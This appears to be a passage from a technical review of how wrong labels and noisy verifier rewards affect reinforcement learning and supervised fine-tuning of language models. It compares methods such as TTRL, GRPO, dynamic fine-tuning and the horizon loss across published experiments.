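When a label is wrong, some of the rewards based on it are still right. The verifier in the eight-answer example correctly gives the 9 a reward of zero, but only because 9 doesn't match the wrong label. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang et al., 2025) uses this effect to explain how a model can learn from labels that are mostly wrong. Its method, test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), trains on unlabeled questions. The model samples 64 answers to each question, the most common one becomes the label, and answers that match it earn a reward of 1.

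At the start of a Qwen2.5-Math-7B run on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, only 37% of the labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. Later in the run, label accuracy rarely exceeded 50%, while reward accuracy stayed above 75%.

On a mislabelled question, the verifier makes a mistake when it rejects the true answer and when it accepts an answer that matches the label. It treats every other answer correctly, so:

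reward accuracy = 1 − π(true answer) − π(wrong label)

In the eight-answer group, the reward accuracy is 1 − 5/8 − 2/8, or one in eight. If a weaker model gave one 12, two 15s and five other wrong answers, the accuracy would be five in eight. Scattered mistakes make the rewards more accurate, and the base model's answers on AIME 2024 were very scattered, with the most common answer making up only 16.6% of them. All the reward errors came from the 63% of questions with wrong labels, so about 87% of the rewards on those questions must have been right.

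Reward accuracy is a poor guide to what the model learns, however. Before training, the model solved 12.9% of the AIME problems, so a verifier that rejected every answer would have been right about 87% of the time, but the model would have learned nothing from it. In the weaker model's group, reward accuracy is five times as high as in the original group, but the advantages are still +1.73 for each answer of 15 and −0.58 for every other answer. On a mislabelled question, every reward of 1 goes to a wrong answer, no matter how many of the zeros are correct.

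Other features of TTRL must therefore account for much of its success in raising accuracy on AIME 2024 to 40.2%. On the questions with correct labels, all the rewards were correct, and what the model learned there could carry over to the other questions. TTRL also recomputes its labels as the model improves, whereas a wrong label in an ordinary dataset stays wrong for the whole run. Zuo and colleagues count this recomputation among the reasons that the method works.

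TTRL has a corresponding weakness. Its labels come from the model's own samples, so a wrong label is always active. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer can then earn rewards and gain a larger share of the votes each round. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) cite a run with majority-vote labels in which reward accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within some 260 steps. The training reward kept rising, so it did not reveal the problem.

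### Independent errors in the reward

A verifier can also make mistakes when the label is correct. It may reject a right answer for its format, or accept a wrong program that the tests fail to catch. The simplest way to model such errors is to suppose that each verdict has a fixed chance of being wrong, independent of every other verdict. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the probability that the verifier accepts a right answer, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Let r* be the reward that a perfect verifier would give, 1 or 0. Then:

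expected noisy reward = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × r*

The formula gives the FPR for a wrong answer, where r* is 0, and the TPR for a right one. The FPR term is the same for every answer, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's average. This leaves the true reward multiplied by J = TPR − FPR, which statisticians call Youden's index. If the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, J is 0.7, so right answers receive on average 0.7 more reward than wrong ones, instead of 1. As in Ghosh and colleagues' theorem, the noise shrinks the differences between answers without changing their order.

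*Rate or Fate?* works out where training leads under such errors. Let p now be the probability that the model answers a question wrongly. The expected advantage of a right answer exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. In the simplest case, with one right and one wrong kind of answer, p changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η(J/σ)p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. When J is positive, p falls towards zero and the model learns the right answer. When J is zero, training has no direction. When J is negative, p rises towards 1. Noise that leaves J above zero thus changes the rate of learning but not its "fate". In the paper's coding experiments, accuracy rose when J was positive, hardly moved at zero and collapsed at −0.1.

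According to the paper, training takes roughly twice as many steps when J is 0.5. If the verifier makes both kinds of error equally often, this is correct at p = 0.5, but by the same equation progress at p = 0.01 is almost nine times slower than with a perfect verifier. With a perfect verifier, the rewards hardly vary once nearly every answer is right, and dividing by their small standard deviation enlarges the updates. A verifier that still rejects some right answers keeps the standard deviation high, so the model loses this late acceleration.

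A delay of this size lowers accuracy in a run of fixed length. It also lowers accuracy in longer runs if training penalizes drift from a reference copy, because the reward and the penalty then balance at an error rate above zero. That rate is higher when J is smaller. Gupta and Joshi find that random errors in the studies they review mostly slow learning, but lower final accuracy under a fixed budget or a drift penalty.

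### Errors that repeat on one question

The result in *Rate or Fate?* depends on the errors being independent. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) define this condition in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. Verifier noise is random if, given whether an answer is right, the chance of a verifier error depends on neither the question nor the answer. A wrong label violates both parts of this condition because it affects only one question and favours one particular answer to it.

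If errors are independent, a verifier with a TPR of 0.9 rejects a right answer one time in ten. The chance that it rejects five right answers in a row is one in 100,000, so over many samples its verdicts favour the right answer. But if the right answer is 12 and the label is 15, the verifier rejects 12 every time, and more samples or more passes through the data only repeat the error.

An average over the dataset can hide this. On a mislabelled question the TPR is 0, because the verifier rejects every right answer. The FPR is the share of wrong answers that match the label, which is two out of three in the eight-answer group, so J on that question is −0.67. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 questions, the model's answers to each are split 5, 2 and 1 as in the example, and 100 of the labels are wrong in the same way as the 15. Over the whole dataset the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and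 6.7% of wrong ones, and these averages are the same as for a verifier that makes independent errors at those rates.

| | Independent errors | 100 wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| TPR over the dataset | 90% | 90% |
| FPR over the dataset | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| J over the dataset | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| J on 900 of the questions | 0.83 | 1 |
| J on the other 100 | 0.83 | −0.67 |
| Eventual accuracy, if questions don't affect each other | 100% | 90% |

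With independent errors, the model eventually learns all 1,000 correct answers. With wrong labels, it learns 900 correct answers faster but also learns 100 wrong ones. The overall J is 0.83 in both cases, but it predicts the outcome only when the errors are independent.

Applying the threshold to each question separately gives the right direction at the start of training. An inactive wrong label has a J of zero, which matches the waste, and an active one has a J below zero, which matches the harm. But J changes during training, whereas *Rate or Fate?* treats it as constant. As 15 becomes more common among the model's wrong answers, the FPR on the question rises towards 1 and J falls towards −1. The error therefore reinforces itself, while the rates of independent errors stay the same throughout training.

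What the model learns from the 900 clean questions may keep it from learning some of the 100 wrong labels. Gupta and Joshi report one experiment in which a model learned almost as well with the rewards inverted on 40% of the questions as with no errors. Inverting the reward on a question gives a J of −1, which is worse than the −0.67 in the example. But inversion rewards every wrong answer, so it favours no particular mistake, whereas a wrong label rewards only one.

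The same distinction applies to errors in TTRL's majority votes. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates cases in which the model's most common answer is wrong from cases in which the sampled majority differs from that answer by chance. Sampling more answers reduces the chance errors, but when the model's most common answer is wrong, it makes the vote more likely to select that answer.

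Errors can also depend on a feature of the answer rather than on the question. In one arithmetic experiment, Egashira and colleagues used a verifier that accepted any answer within a set margin of the true one. They then narrowed the margin to cover only answers on one side of the true one. This produced fewer false positives at the start of training, but the model ended up worse, probably because the remaining errors were all in the same direction and steadily pushed it towards overestimates or underestimates.

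Real verifiers often repeat their errors. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) argues that most robustness studies model verifier errors as random corruption, whereas real errors persist from one attempt at a task to the next. For instance, if no test covers an edge case, every program that fails only on that case will pass. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a rule-based checker's failures had a correlation of 0.53 among eight answers to the same question. Independent errors would have a correlation of zero, although some of the 0.53 may arise because hard questions produce more failures.

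This difference explains much of the disagreement about how well RLVR tolerates noise. According to Gupta and Joshi, the studies that found an imperfect verifier good enough mostly flipped rewards at random, while Zhu and Kang, who found noisy data destructive, used wrong labels drawn from a model's own mistakes. Some methods correct the reward for known error rates, but they too assume the errors depend only on whether an answer is right. Even exact rates for the whole dataset therefore don't identify which questions have the wrong labels.

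## Experiments that change only the loss or the source of the data

Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in at least three ways that could change the effect of a wrong label. It maximises the label's probability instead of its logarithm, it trains on answers that the model samples itself, and it learns nothing from questions where every sampled answer earns the same reward. Several experiments vary one of these differences and keep the others fixed. Most use data without deliberate label errors, so they show how that difference affects training but give only indirect evidence about annotation errors.

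### The objective without sampling

Image classification allows a test of the objective alone. It has a short, fixed list of possible answers, so a program can calculate the expected reward and its gradient exactly, without sampling. Osband calls training on this gradient "exact policy gradient" and compares it with cross-entropy, using the same network, data and learning rate.

On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, exact policy gradient trained a standard network (ResNet-50) to an expected accuracy of only 4.2% with the original labels, while cross-entropy reached 62%. Expected accuracy is the average probability that the network gives to the right class. Exact policy gradient stayed below 5% at every learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.01. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the gap was much smaller. Exact policy gradient reached 96.4% top-1 accuracy, which counts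 only the most likely class, against 97.3% for cross-entropy, and it caught up when training ran ten times as long.

The gradient weights from the theory may explain why the two datasets differ so much. An untrained network gives each ImageNet label a probability of about 0.001. Once the network has learned some labels to a probability of 0.5, the expected-reward objective weights them about 250 times as heavily as labels still at 0.001, which therefore get almost no training. With ten digits, the starting probability is 0.1 and the ratio is less than 3.

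Osband then replaced a share of the training labels with random wrong classes and kept the test labels clean. On MNIST, exact policy gradient made more top-1 errors than cross-entropy when the training labels were clean, but fewer on average once at least 20% were wrong. Because the experiment did not sample or filter answers, this reversal is direct evidence that the objective itself gives some protection, but only against uniform random errors on an easy task. Osband did not run exact policy gradient on ImageNet with flipped labels, where it would have started almost 60 points behind cross-entropy.

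### The horizon loss

If expected reward neglects hard labels early in training and cross-entropy memorises wrong ones late, a loss that moves from cross-entropy to expected reward during the run might avoid both faults. Osband's *horizon loss* does this. Let z be a label's logit gap, p = σ(z) its probability, and H the amount by which the remaining training could raise the gap. The weight on the label is

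σ(z + H) × (1 − p)

The first factor is the probability the label would reach if it received all the remaining training. The second is the probability it still lacks. The table compares an unlikely label with one that has a probability of 0.5.

| Remaining training, H | Weight at p = 0.01 | Weight at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.026 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 0.0099 | 0.25 |

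The weights match those of cross-entropy when H is large and those of expected reward when H is zero. In between, the loss drops the labels that the network can no longer learn in the steps that remain. Osband estimates H by summing the learning rates of all remaining steps and multiplying by a constant. On ImageNet, H starts at about 450, so the horizon loss is almost identical to cross-entropy until the last few percent of the run.

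With clean labels, the horizon loss raised ResNet-50's top-1 accuracy from 67.4% with cross-entropy to 69.6%. The gain was 3.3 points with 10% of the labels flipped and 7.3 points with 50% flipped. On MNIST, the gain grew from 0.1 to 2.7 points over the same range.

Osband also tracked the probability that the MNIST network gave to the flipped labels when 30% of the labels were wrong. Under cross-entropy, this probability dipped early, while the network was learning what the digits look like, and then rose for the rest of training as the network memorised the errors. Under the horizon loss, it followed the same path for the first half of training and then fell, ending at about a third of the cross-entropy value. The horizon loss never directly lowers any label's probability, so the fall must come from parameters that the mislabelled images share with correctly labelled ones. Clean questions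 can help with mislabelled ones in reinforcement learning in much the same way.

The size of these gains depends on the training recipe. Osband chose the constant in H using test accuracy, and kept the learning rate fixed in the noise experiments. With a decaying learning rate, the gain on clean ImageNet shrank to about 0.6 points. The exact formula seems to matter less than the order of the two objectives. On MNIST, training with cross-entropy and then switching to exact policy gradient for the last tenth of the steps did about as well as the horizon loss. On ResNet-50, no fixed H did as well as an H that shrank.

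### Weighting tokens by their probability

In language models, the same change of objective takes one extra factor in the SFT loss. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, derive it by rewriting SFT as reinforcement learning. Suppose that the model samples an output, earns a reward of 1 if the output is identical to the label, and divides that reward by the label's probability p. On average, this gives exactly the SFT gradient. The division by p is what makes unlikely labels pull so hard, and multiplying the loss by p removes it. Their method, *dynamic fine-tuning*, does the multiplication token by token:

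loss = −Σ p̄ₜ log pₜ

Here pₜ is the probability of the label's t-th token, and the bar marks a copy that training treats as a constant. The gradient is therefore the same as that of the loss −p, which Li and colleagues compare with the usual −log p.

Li and colleagues' theorem predicts that −p suits models that already predict their labels well, and their experiments on mathematics fit this prediction. The table gives average accuracy (%) on five mathematics tests after training on NuminaMath, a large set of problems with worked solutions. One column shows the results of training with −log p but skipping every token that the model gives a probability below 0.2.

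| Model | Before training | −log p | −log p, unlikely tokens skipped | −p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.9 | 6.5 | 10.3 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.5 | 11.1 | 18.7 | 19.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.0 | 17.0 | 32.0 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.2 | 22.7 | 38.2 | 36.5 |

Skipping the unlikely tokens gives nearly all the benefit of −p, so most of the damage under −log p comes from those tokens. On medical questions, where the models gave the training tokens an average probability of about 0.5, the two losses performed about equally well. On puzzles built from letters drawn in text characters, −log p did better. Qwen2.5-7B solved 35.2% of them after training with −log p and none after training with −p. The better loss also depended on model size. When Li and colleagues kept the data fixed in general instruction tuning, −log p gave the better 3-billion-parameter model, and −p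 became more effective as model size increased to 14 billion parameters.

Wu and colleagues found the same weakness on factual questions. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, ordinary SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, but dynamic fine-tuning lowered it to 30.1%. A model can't use reasoning to work out a fact it doesn't know, so it gives the correct label as low a probability as an error.

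Neither paper added errors to the labels in these main experiments, so the gains on mathematics don't show that −p protects against wrong answers. Many of the unlikely tokens were probably not wrong. Wu and colleagues report that the tokens with the lowest probability after dynamic fine-tuning were mostly punctuation and connecting words, such as "the" and "let". If so, −p helps with imprecise labels, by not forcing the model to copy another writer's phrasing. Li and colleagues' small OpenBookQA test is better evidence on annotation errors because they introduced wrong labels.

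Weighting by token also differs from rewarding a whole answer. In the problem about the class of students, an annotator who forgets to divide by 2 writes 12 × 3 = 36. The model may assign a low probability to the step that omits the division, but after "12 × 3 =" the token 36 is likely and gets close to full weight. Dynamic fine-tuning would reduce the weight of the mistaken step but not of the wrong answer that follows from it. When Wu and colleagues weighted each solution by the probability of its entire text, which is closer to the expected-reward objective, the model hardly learned, because any particular long solution has a tiny probability. Its average score was 15.8%, compared with 15.9% before training.

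### Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers

Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on about 140,000 correct solutions sampled from the model itself. Together with their main experiment, this separates the effect of the loss from the effect of the data source. The figures are average accuracy (%) on five mathematics tests.

| Loss | Solutions from NuminaMath | The model's own correct solutions |
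|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 18.0 | 24.0 |
| Dynamic fine-tuning | 31.6 | 35.4 |

Changing the loss added 11 to 14 points, and changing the source of the solutions added 4 to 6. GRPO, which samples new answers throughout training, reached 32.0%. In these results, the objective mattered more than who wrote the solutions. But Wu and colleagues scored answers sampled at random from each model, and expected-reward objectives concentrate probability on fewer answers. Some of the advantage may therefore come from sampling the most likely answer more often, even if that answer did not change.

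In *Is It RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) avoids this problem by scoring each model's greedy answer, which the model produces by taking the most likely token at every step. The task is to apply a chain of filters and operations to a range of whole numbers and give the resulting integer. A program computes the answers, so the labels contain no errors. Chaudhry compares GRPO with *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*, in which the model samples many answers in a single round, a verifier discards the wrong ones, and SFT trains the model on the rest. Both methods start from Qwen3-4B-Base and use the same questions and verifier.

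Before training, the model answered 67.3% of the test questions correctly. It scored between 65.9% and 69.6% after rejection-sampling fine-tuning, depending on the training questions, and between 74.3% and 78.8% after GRPO. With each set of training questions, the model scored 8 to 11 points higher after GRPO, even though Chaudhry tuned rejection-sampling fine-tuning over 27 runs and did not tune GRPO.

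Chaudhry then tested two explanations for the gap. The first was that GRPO in effect filters its questions, so Chaudhry fine-tuned only on the 73 of 100 questions for which the model's samples included both right and wrong answers. Accuracy was 2.7 points lower. The second was that GRPO trains on fresher samples. Three rounds of fine-tuning, each on answers from the latest version of the model, recovered 3.2 points of a 10.9-point gap, or about 30%. The rest of the gap combines the effects of several other differences, including GRPO's use of wrong answers, its 300 refreshes of the samples and its higher learning rate.

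The comparison may understate what fine-tuning can do. Only 595 of the 7,961 accepted answers in the mixed set came from hard questions, where GRPO made most of its gain. Chaudhry also cites work by Xiong and colleagues in which filtered fine-tuning, using new samples at every iteration and a far larger pool of questions, came close to GRPO.

If the label were wrong, as in the earlier group of eight answers, rejection-sampling fine-tuning would train only on the two 15s that match it. Unlike GRPO, it would not directly push the correct 12s down. If no answer matched the label, neither method would train the model on that question. The protection against inactive wrong labels therefore comes from sampling answers and checking them, which a developer can do without reinforcement learning. GRPO's use of rejected answers may well explain part of its lead when labels are correct, but it adds to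 the harm when a wrong label is active.

### "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes"

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, a 2025 study by Chu and colleagues whose title is the best-known statement of the difference between the two methods, found that reinforcement learning transferred better to new variants of text and image tasks, while SFT tended to memorise its training data. Transfer to new tasks is different from copying wrong labels, so the study does not settle the question of label noise, though people sometimes cite it as if it did. Two later papers trace much of the transfer gap to the data.

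In *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied models that take images and text. They had the model answer each training question eight times, and called it easy if all eight answers were right, hard if all were wrong and medium otherwise. GRPO in effect skips the easy and hard questions, but SFT trains on them. Lu and colleagues suspected that training on the hard questions made SFT generalize worse.

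The results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B are average accuracies on four test sets that differ from the training data, such as drawings and paintings of objects that appeared only in photographs during training. Ordinary SFT scored 57.6%, GRPO 59.5%, SFT on medium questions 60.4% and SFT on everything except the hard questions 62.1%. Hard questions made up only 13.5% of the ImageNet training data, but they produced much larger gradients than the others. Leaving them out lowered accuracy on photographs like those in the training set from 93.7% to 91.4%.

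Lu and colleagues did not add label errors, and only suggest that hard examples may encourage the model to fit noisy or ambiguous patterns. Their filter treats a question as hard if none of the eight answers matches the label. It would therefore remove inactive wrong labels before SFT, along with correct labels that the model has yet to learn. It would keep most active wrong labels, because the model sometimes agrees with them. The filter probably didn't help Chaudhry because rejection sampling had already discarded every solution that the verifier didn't accept. Filtering by difficulty can help more when the labels come from outside the model, as human annotations do.

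Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, look at the amount of data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on both mathematics and twelve kinds of general reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised the general reasoning score from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per question did about as well as reinforcement learning on mathematics but worse on general reasoning. Solutions from the model's own RL-trained version transferred better than solutions from the larger Qwen3-14B, and a 70/30 mixture of the two did better than either alone.

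In this comparison, SFT had one solution per question, whereas reinforcement learning had eight. When Hou and colleagues matched the number of correct solutions, about 39,000, SFT came close to reinforcement learning on general reasoning. They then added about 98,000 solutions with *wrong* final answers to match the total number of samples, and SFT performed as well as reinforcement learning. With the sources mixed 90% to 10%, SFT did better than reinforcement learning.

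About 71% of the solutions in the larger dataset were therefore wrong, and SFT still improved. Hou and colleagues suggest that a solution with a wrong ending can contain many correct steps, and also find that larger datasets cover more of the rare methods for solving a problem. This result fits poorly with the expectation that SFT gets worse in proportion to the error rate of its data. But it doesn't show that the model ignored the errors, because the reported scores are for questions outside the training data, and Hou and colleagues do not measure how often the model repeated the wrong answers it had trained on.

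### The same wrong transcripts for both methods

*Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets* (Kumar, Labrak and colleagues, 2026) compares SFT and GRPO on the same faulty labels for a model that transcribes speech. The model feeds recorded sound into Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. The recordings were about 54 hours of telephone calls to banks, transcribed with some errors by Whisper, an existing speech recogniser. SFT trained the model to reproduce these transcripts, while GRPO sampled four transcripts of each recording from the model and rewarded them for agreeing with Whisper's.

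The reward is 1 minus the *word error rate*, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the length of the reference. Suppose that Whisper gets one word wrong in a ten-word sentence, and that all four samples have the right word in that place but contain 0, 1, 2 and 3 mistakes elsewhere. Their rewards are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. With a correct reference, each reward would be 0.1 higher, and the advantages would be exactly the same. The error matters only if at least one sample repeats it, which makes it an active wrong label in the sense of *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*

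The table gives the word error rate (%) of the labels and of the trained models on a test set with correct transcripts, so lower is better. The four Whisper models are listed from weakest to strongest.

| Source of labels | Label errors | SFT | GRPO | SFT, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Tiny | 26.4 | 32.1 | 14.1 | 22.8 |
| Whisper Small | 17.2 | 20.2 | 12.7 | 17.4 |
| Whisper Medium | 16.6 | 18.1 | 12.6 | 17.2 |
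| Whisper Large-V3 | 14.6 | 17.2 | 12.2 | 16.3 |
| Correct transcripts | 0 | 10.3 | 10.8 | 9.5 |

SFT was slightly better than GRPO with correct transcripts, but GRPO was better in every comparison with Whisper's transcripts, and its lead grew with the error rate. GRPO on the worst labels beat SFT on the best Whisper labels. The pattern held for three other speech recognisers and for calls about healthcare and insurance. GRPO had no advantage on correct labels, so its lead on faulty ones is hard to explain by GRPO being better in general.

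Kumar and colleagues also counted how many of Whisper's wrong words the trained model reproduced in its own transcripts. After SFT, it reproduced nearly all of them. The abstract reports 27% for GRPO, but only for recordings with more than ten errors in the label. When the label had a single error, the GRPO-trained model reproduced it 68% of the time. Before GRPO, the wrong words had appeared in only 10 to 30% of samples, so many became more common during training. Either the reward reinforced them, or the improving model began to mistranscribe the same difficult words as Whisper.

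Running SFT first removed most of the benefit. The wrong words then appeared in more than 95% of samples, so they were nearly always active. The samples also became so alike that the standard deviation of the rewards fell from 0.06–0.09 to about 0.01, which left GRPO little to learn from. With correct transcripts, SFT followed by GRPO gave the best result. SFT was necessary for Hindi, Hebrew, Vietnamese and Serbian, because the English-trained model wrote them as English-sounding syllables and never sampled anything close to a correct transcript.

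The two arms differ in more than how they use the labels. SFT's learning rate was five times GRPO's, and only GRPO had a penalty for drifting from the starting model. SFT with a lower learning rate or a similar penalty might have copied fewer errors. GRPO also benefits from a graded reward, which most work on reasoning doesn't use. If the reward were all-or-nothing for matching the reference, the four samples in the example would all score zero, and the model would learn nothing from the nine correct words.

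We know of no comparable head-to-head experiment on text-only tasks, such as one in mathematics that gives the same wrong answers to SFT and to the RL verifier. Misra and colleagues run the two methods in sequence, not side by side.

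## Experiments that corrupt supervised fine-tuning data

Neural networks can memorise wrong labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) randomly labelled every image in CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Standard networks still reached zero training error but did no better than chance on new images. On ImageNet, a network learned 95.2% of about a million random labels. When the researchers randomised only some of the CIFAR10 labels, the networks still fitted every label, and their error on new images rose steadily with the share of random labels.

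Networks take longer to learn the wrong labels, however. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) randomised between 20% and 80% of the labels in two image datasets. Accuracy on new images peaked before the network had fitted its training labels, then fell as it fitted the wrong ones. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, slowed memorisation of random labels without lowering accuracy on real ones.

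Small language models also learn the correct rule first and memorise the wrong labels later. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained one from scratch on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, 5% of them with wrong sums, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143 instead of 5485. After 4,000 steps the model gave the true first digit for nearly all the mislabelled additions, although it had never seen their correct sums. After about 5,000 steps it began to give the wrong labels instead, and by the end of training it reproduced almost all of them. It still answered nearly all new additions correctly.

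Du and colleagues examined a model trained on mislabelled additions. In its second layer, they could read off the true first digit for about half of these additions and the wrong one for only about 10%. One layer later the figures were roughly 0% and 100%, so the model worked out the sum and then overwrote it. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that arithmetic models recover the true rule internally even when about 80% of the labels are wrong, but that fitting those labels suppresses it. A model can therefore copy every wrong label in its training set and still do well on new questions, so test accuracy alone can't rule out copying.

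### Corrupted solutions and clean rewards

Misra and colleagues wanted the errors they inserted to resemble those a model makes, so they collected 601 wrong solutions from OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, and sorted them by hand. About 94% fit into six types: an arithmetic slip, an invented number, a wrong operator, a number used in the wrong place, an extra step and a missing step. A program then put one type of error into the first or last equation of a GSM8K solution and recalculated everything after it.

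Each corrupted training set had one of six error types, one of two error locations, one of three combinations of right and wrong steps and answers, and one of ten shares of corrupted solutions, from 10% to 100%. This gave 360 corrupted sets, plus a clean one. The scores below count a question as solved if at least one of two sampled answers is right. "Format-only" examples are three-line additions, explained later.

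| Training | Score on GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|
| SFT on clean solutions | 43.61 |
| SFT with every solution corrupted (average) | 13.80 |
| GRPO without SFT | 35.00 |
| SFT on clean solutions, then GRPO | 60.71 |
| SFT on corrupted solutions, then GRPO (average) | about 60 |
| SFT on 8 correct format-only examples, then GRPO | 60.93 |
| SFT on 8 wrong format-only examples, then GRPO | 69.30 |

SFT performance fell steadily as the share of corrupted solutions grew, and the worst of the 360 models scored almost zero. Correct steps followed by a wrong answer did the most harm, followed by wrong steps with a wrong answer, and then wrong steps with the right answer.

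The cross-entropy weights may explain this result. If the mistake is in the steps and the answer follows from them, the model already gives that answer a high probability, so it gets little weight. A wrong answer after correct steps has a low probability every time, so it gets close to full weight, and the model learns that its answer need not agree with its working. Misra and colleagues don't test this explanation, and their evaluation also favours training sets with right answers, because it checks only the final number.

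Errors in the first equation did more harm than errors in the last, presumably because they spoiled more of the solution. Invented numbers did the least harm, which fits the idea that random errors contain no rule to learn. However, arithmetic slips did more harm than invented numbers, even though their size was also random.

GRPO after SFT brought the average score to within half a point of the clean baseline at every level of corruption. The worst single model ended 1.83 points below that baseline. The GRPO rewards came from the original GSM8K answers, so these results show that GRPO can repair the damage from corrupted fine-tuning data, but they don't show whether it tolerates the same errors in its own rewards.

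The test would have been much harder if the rewards had also used the corrupted answers, because SFT would first have made many of the wrong labels active, as it did with Whisper's transcripts.

Misra and colleagues didn't try a second round of SFT on clean solutions, which might have brought the damaged models back to about 44%. If so, the remaining 17 points would reflect GRPO's advantage on clean data.

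They report almost no correlation between a model's score after SFT and its score after GRPO, and conclude that strong reasoning after SFT is unnecessary. The correlation adds little to the main result because almost all the models that began with GSM8K solutions finished near 60%, which left hardly any variation to predict.

GRPO without SFT reached only 35%, so even SFT on badly corrupted data was better than none. To test how little SFT data is enough, Misra and colleagues wrote examples that teach only the format: a question, one line of working and an answer. In the wrong versions, the arithmetic is nonsense, such as 655 + 115 = 26. SFT on eight of these prepared the model for GRPO better than SFT on thousands of correct GSM8K solutions.

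The model that started with eight wrong examples finished eight points ahead of the one that started with eight correct examples, probably by chance. Nearly all the models that started with 8 to 256 format-only examples beat every model that started with GSM8K solutions, and the one given eight correct examples was the exception. At every size, the model given wrong examples finished no more than about a point behind the one given correct examples.

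SFT seems to have helped here largely by teaching the model the answer format. The test accepts an answer only after a fixed marker, and GRPO without SFT produced badly formatted solutions. With 32 attempts per question instead of two, the model trained without SFT solved 80.1% of the questions, and models trained from the other starting points scored less than ten points higher.

All these figures come from one small model and one dataset of school arithmetic, and format alone is not always enough. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Llama-3.2-3B reached about 30% with reinforcement learning alone, and 30–35% when it was first fine-tuned on examples with empty reasoning or with placeholder tokens in place of reasoning.

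Fine-tuning the model on solutions that included checking results and abandoning failed attempts brought it level with Qwen-2.5-3B, which had reached about 60%. Solutions that included the same steps but were all wrong worked just as well as a starting point for reinforcement learning. Here too, the later reinforcement learning did not reward the model for agreeing with the wrong solutions.

### Long solutions with wrong answers

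Misra and colleagues' models lost two-thirds of their accuracy after SFT on fully corrupted data, but other experiments with wrong solutions found much smaller losses. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long solutions from a reasoning model that often checked its work and changed its approach. They then altered either the content or the arrangement of the steps. The figures are averages over four mathematics tests.

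| Training solutions | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 56.7 |
| Correct | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits randomised | 62.0 |
| All digits randomised | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5 |

Training on solutions with wrong answers kept two-thirds of the gain from training on correct ones. Three questions on AIME 2024, which has only 30, account for 2.5 of the 3.2 points lost. Shuffling or replacing the steps did far more harm, even though it left the correct written solution at the end unchanged. In this experiment, a model learned more from coherent reasoning that reached a wrong answer than from incoherent reasoning followed by a correct solution.

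The result for random digits makes sense given how often each label appears. If 70% of the digits are replaced with random ones, the true digit still appears 37% of the time (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) and each other digit only 7%. When every digit is random, all ten are equally common and 90% of the labels are wrong, which is the limit that Ghosh and colleagues' theorem gives for ten possible answers. The theorem doesn't strictly apply, because each digit also depends on earlier ones that may be corrupt, but the collapse occurs at the noise level it predicts.

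Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*. They sampled 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems from Qwen3-4B and divided them into 22,222 with right answers and 25,778 with wrong ones. Models fine-tuned only on solutions with wrong answers reached 97.7% of the accuracy and 94.7% of the improvement of models fine-tuned on those with right answers. On general, scientific and coding questions, the two groups' average scores mostly differed by no more than about a point.

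They also tested the model on the training questions, a more direct check for copying. Qwen3-4B-Base answered 13.1% of them correctly before training, 36.4% after training on right solutions and 34.6% after training on wrong ones. Memorising the wrong answers would have lowered the score, so the model did not memorise them wholesale.

Yu and colleagues don't report how many of the model's remaining wrong answers match those in the training data, so it may still have copied some. Memorisation was also difficult because the data had more than eight wrong solutions per question on average, probably with various answers, and training went through them only three times.

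Models can learn a lot from wrong solutions partly because many of the steps are right. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) read ten solutions from Gemma-2-27B with wrong answers and ten with right answers. They judged that six of the wrong-answer solutions had only minor problems and that four of the right-answer solutions had fundamentally flawed reasoning. Checking the final answer is therefore a rough way to assess the quality of the steps.

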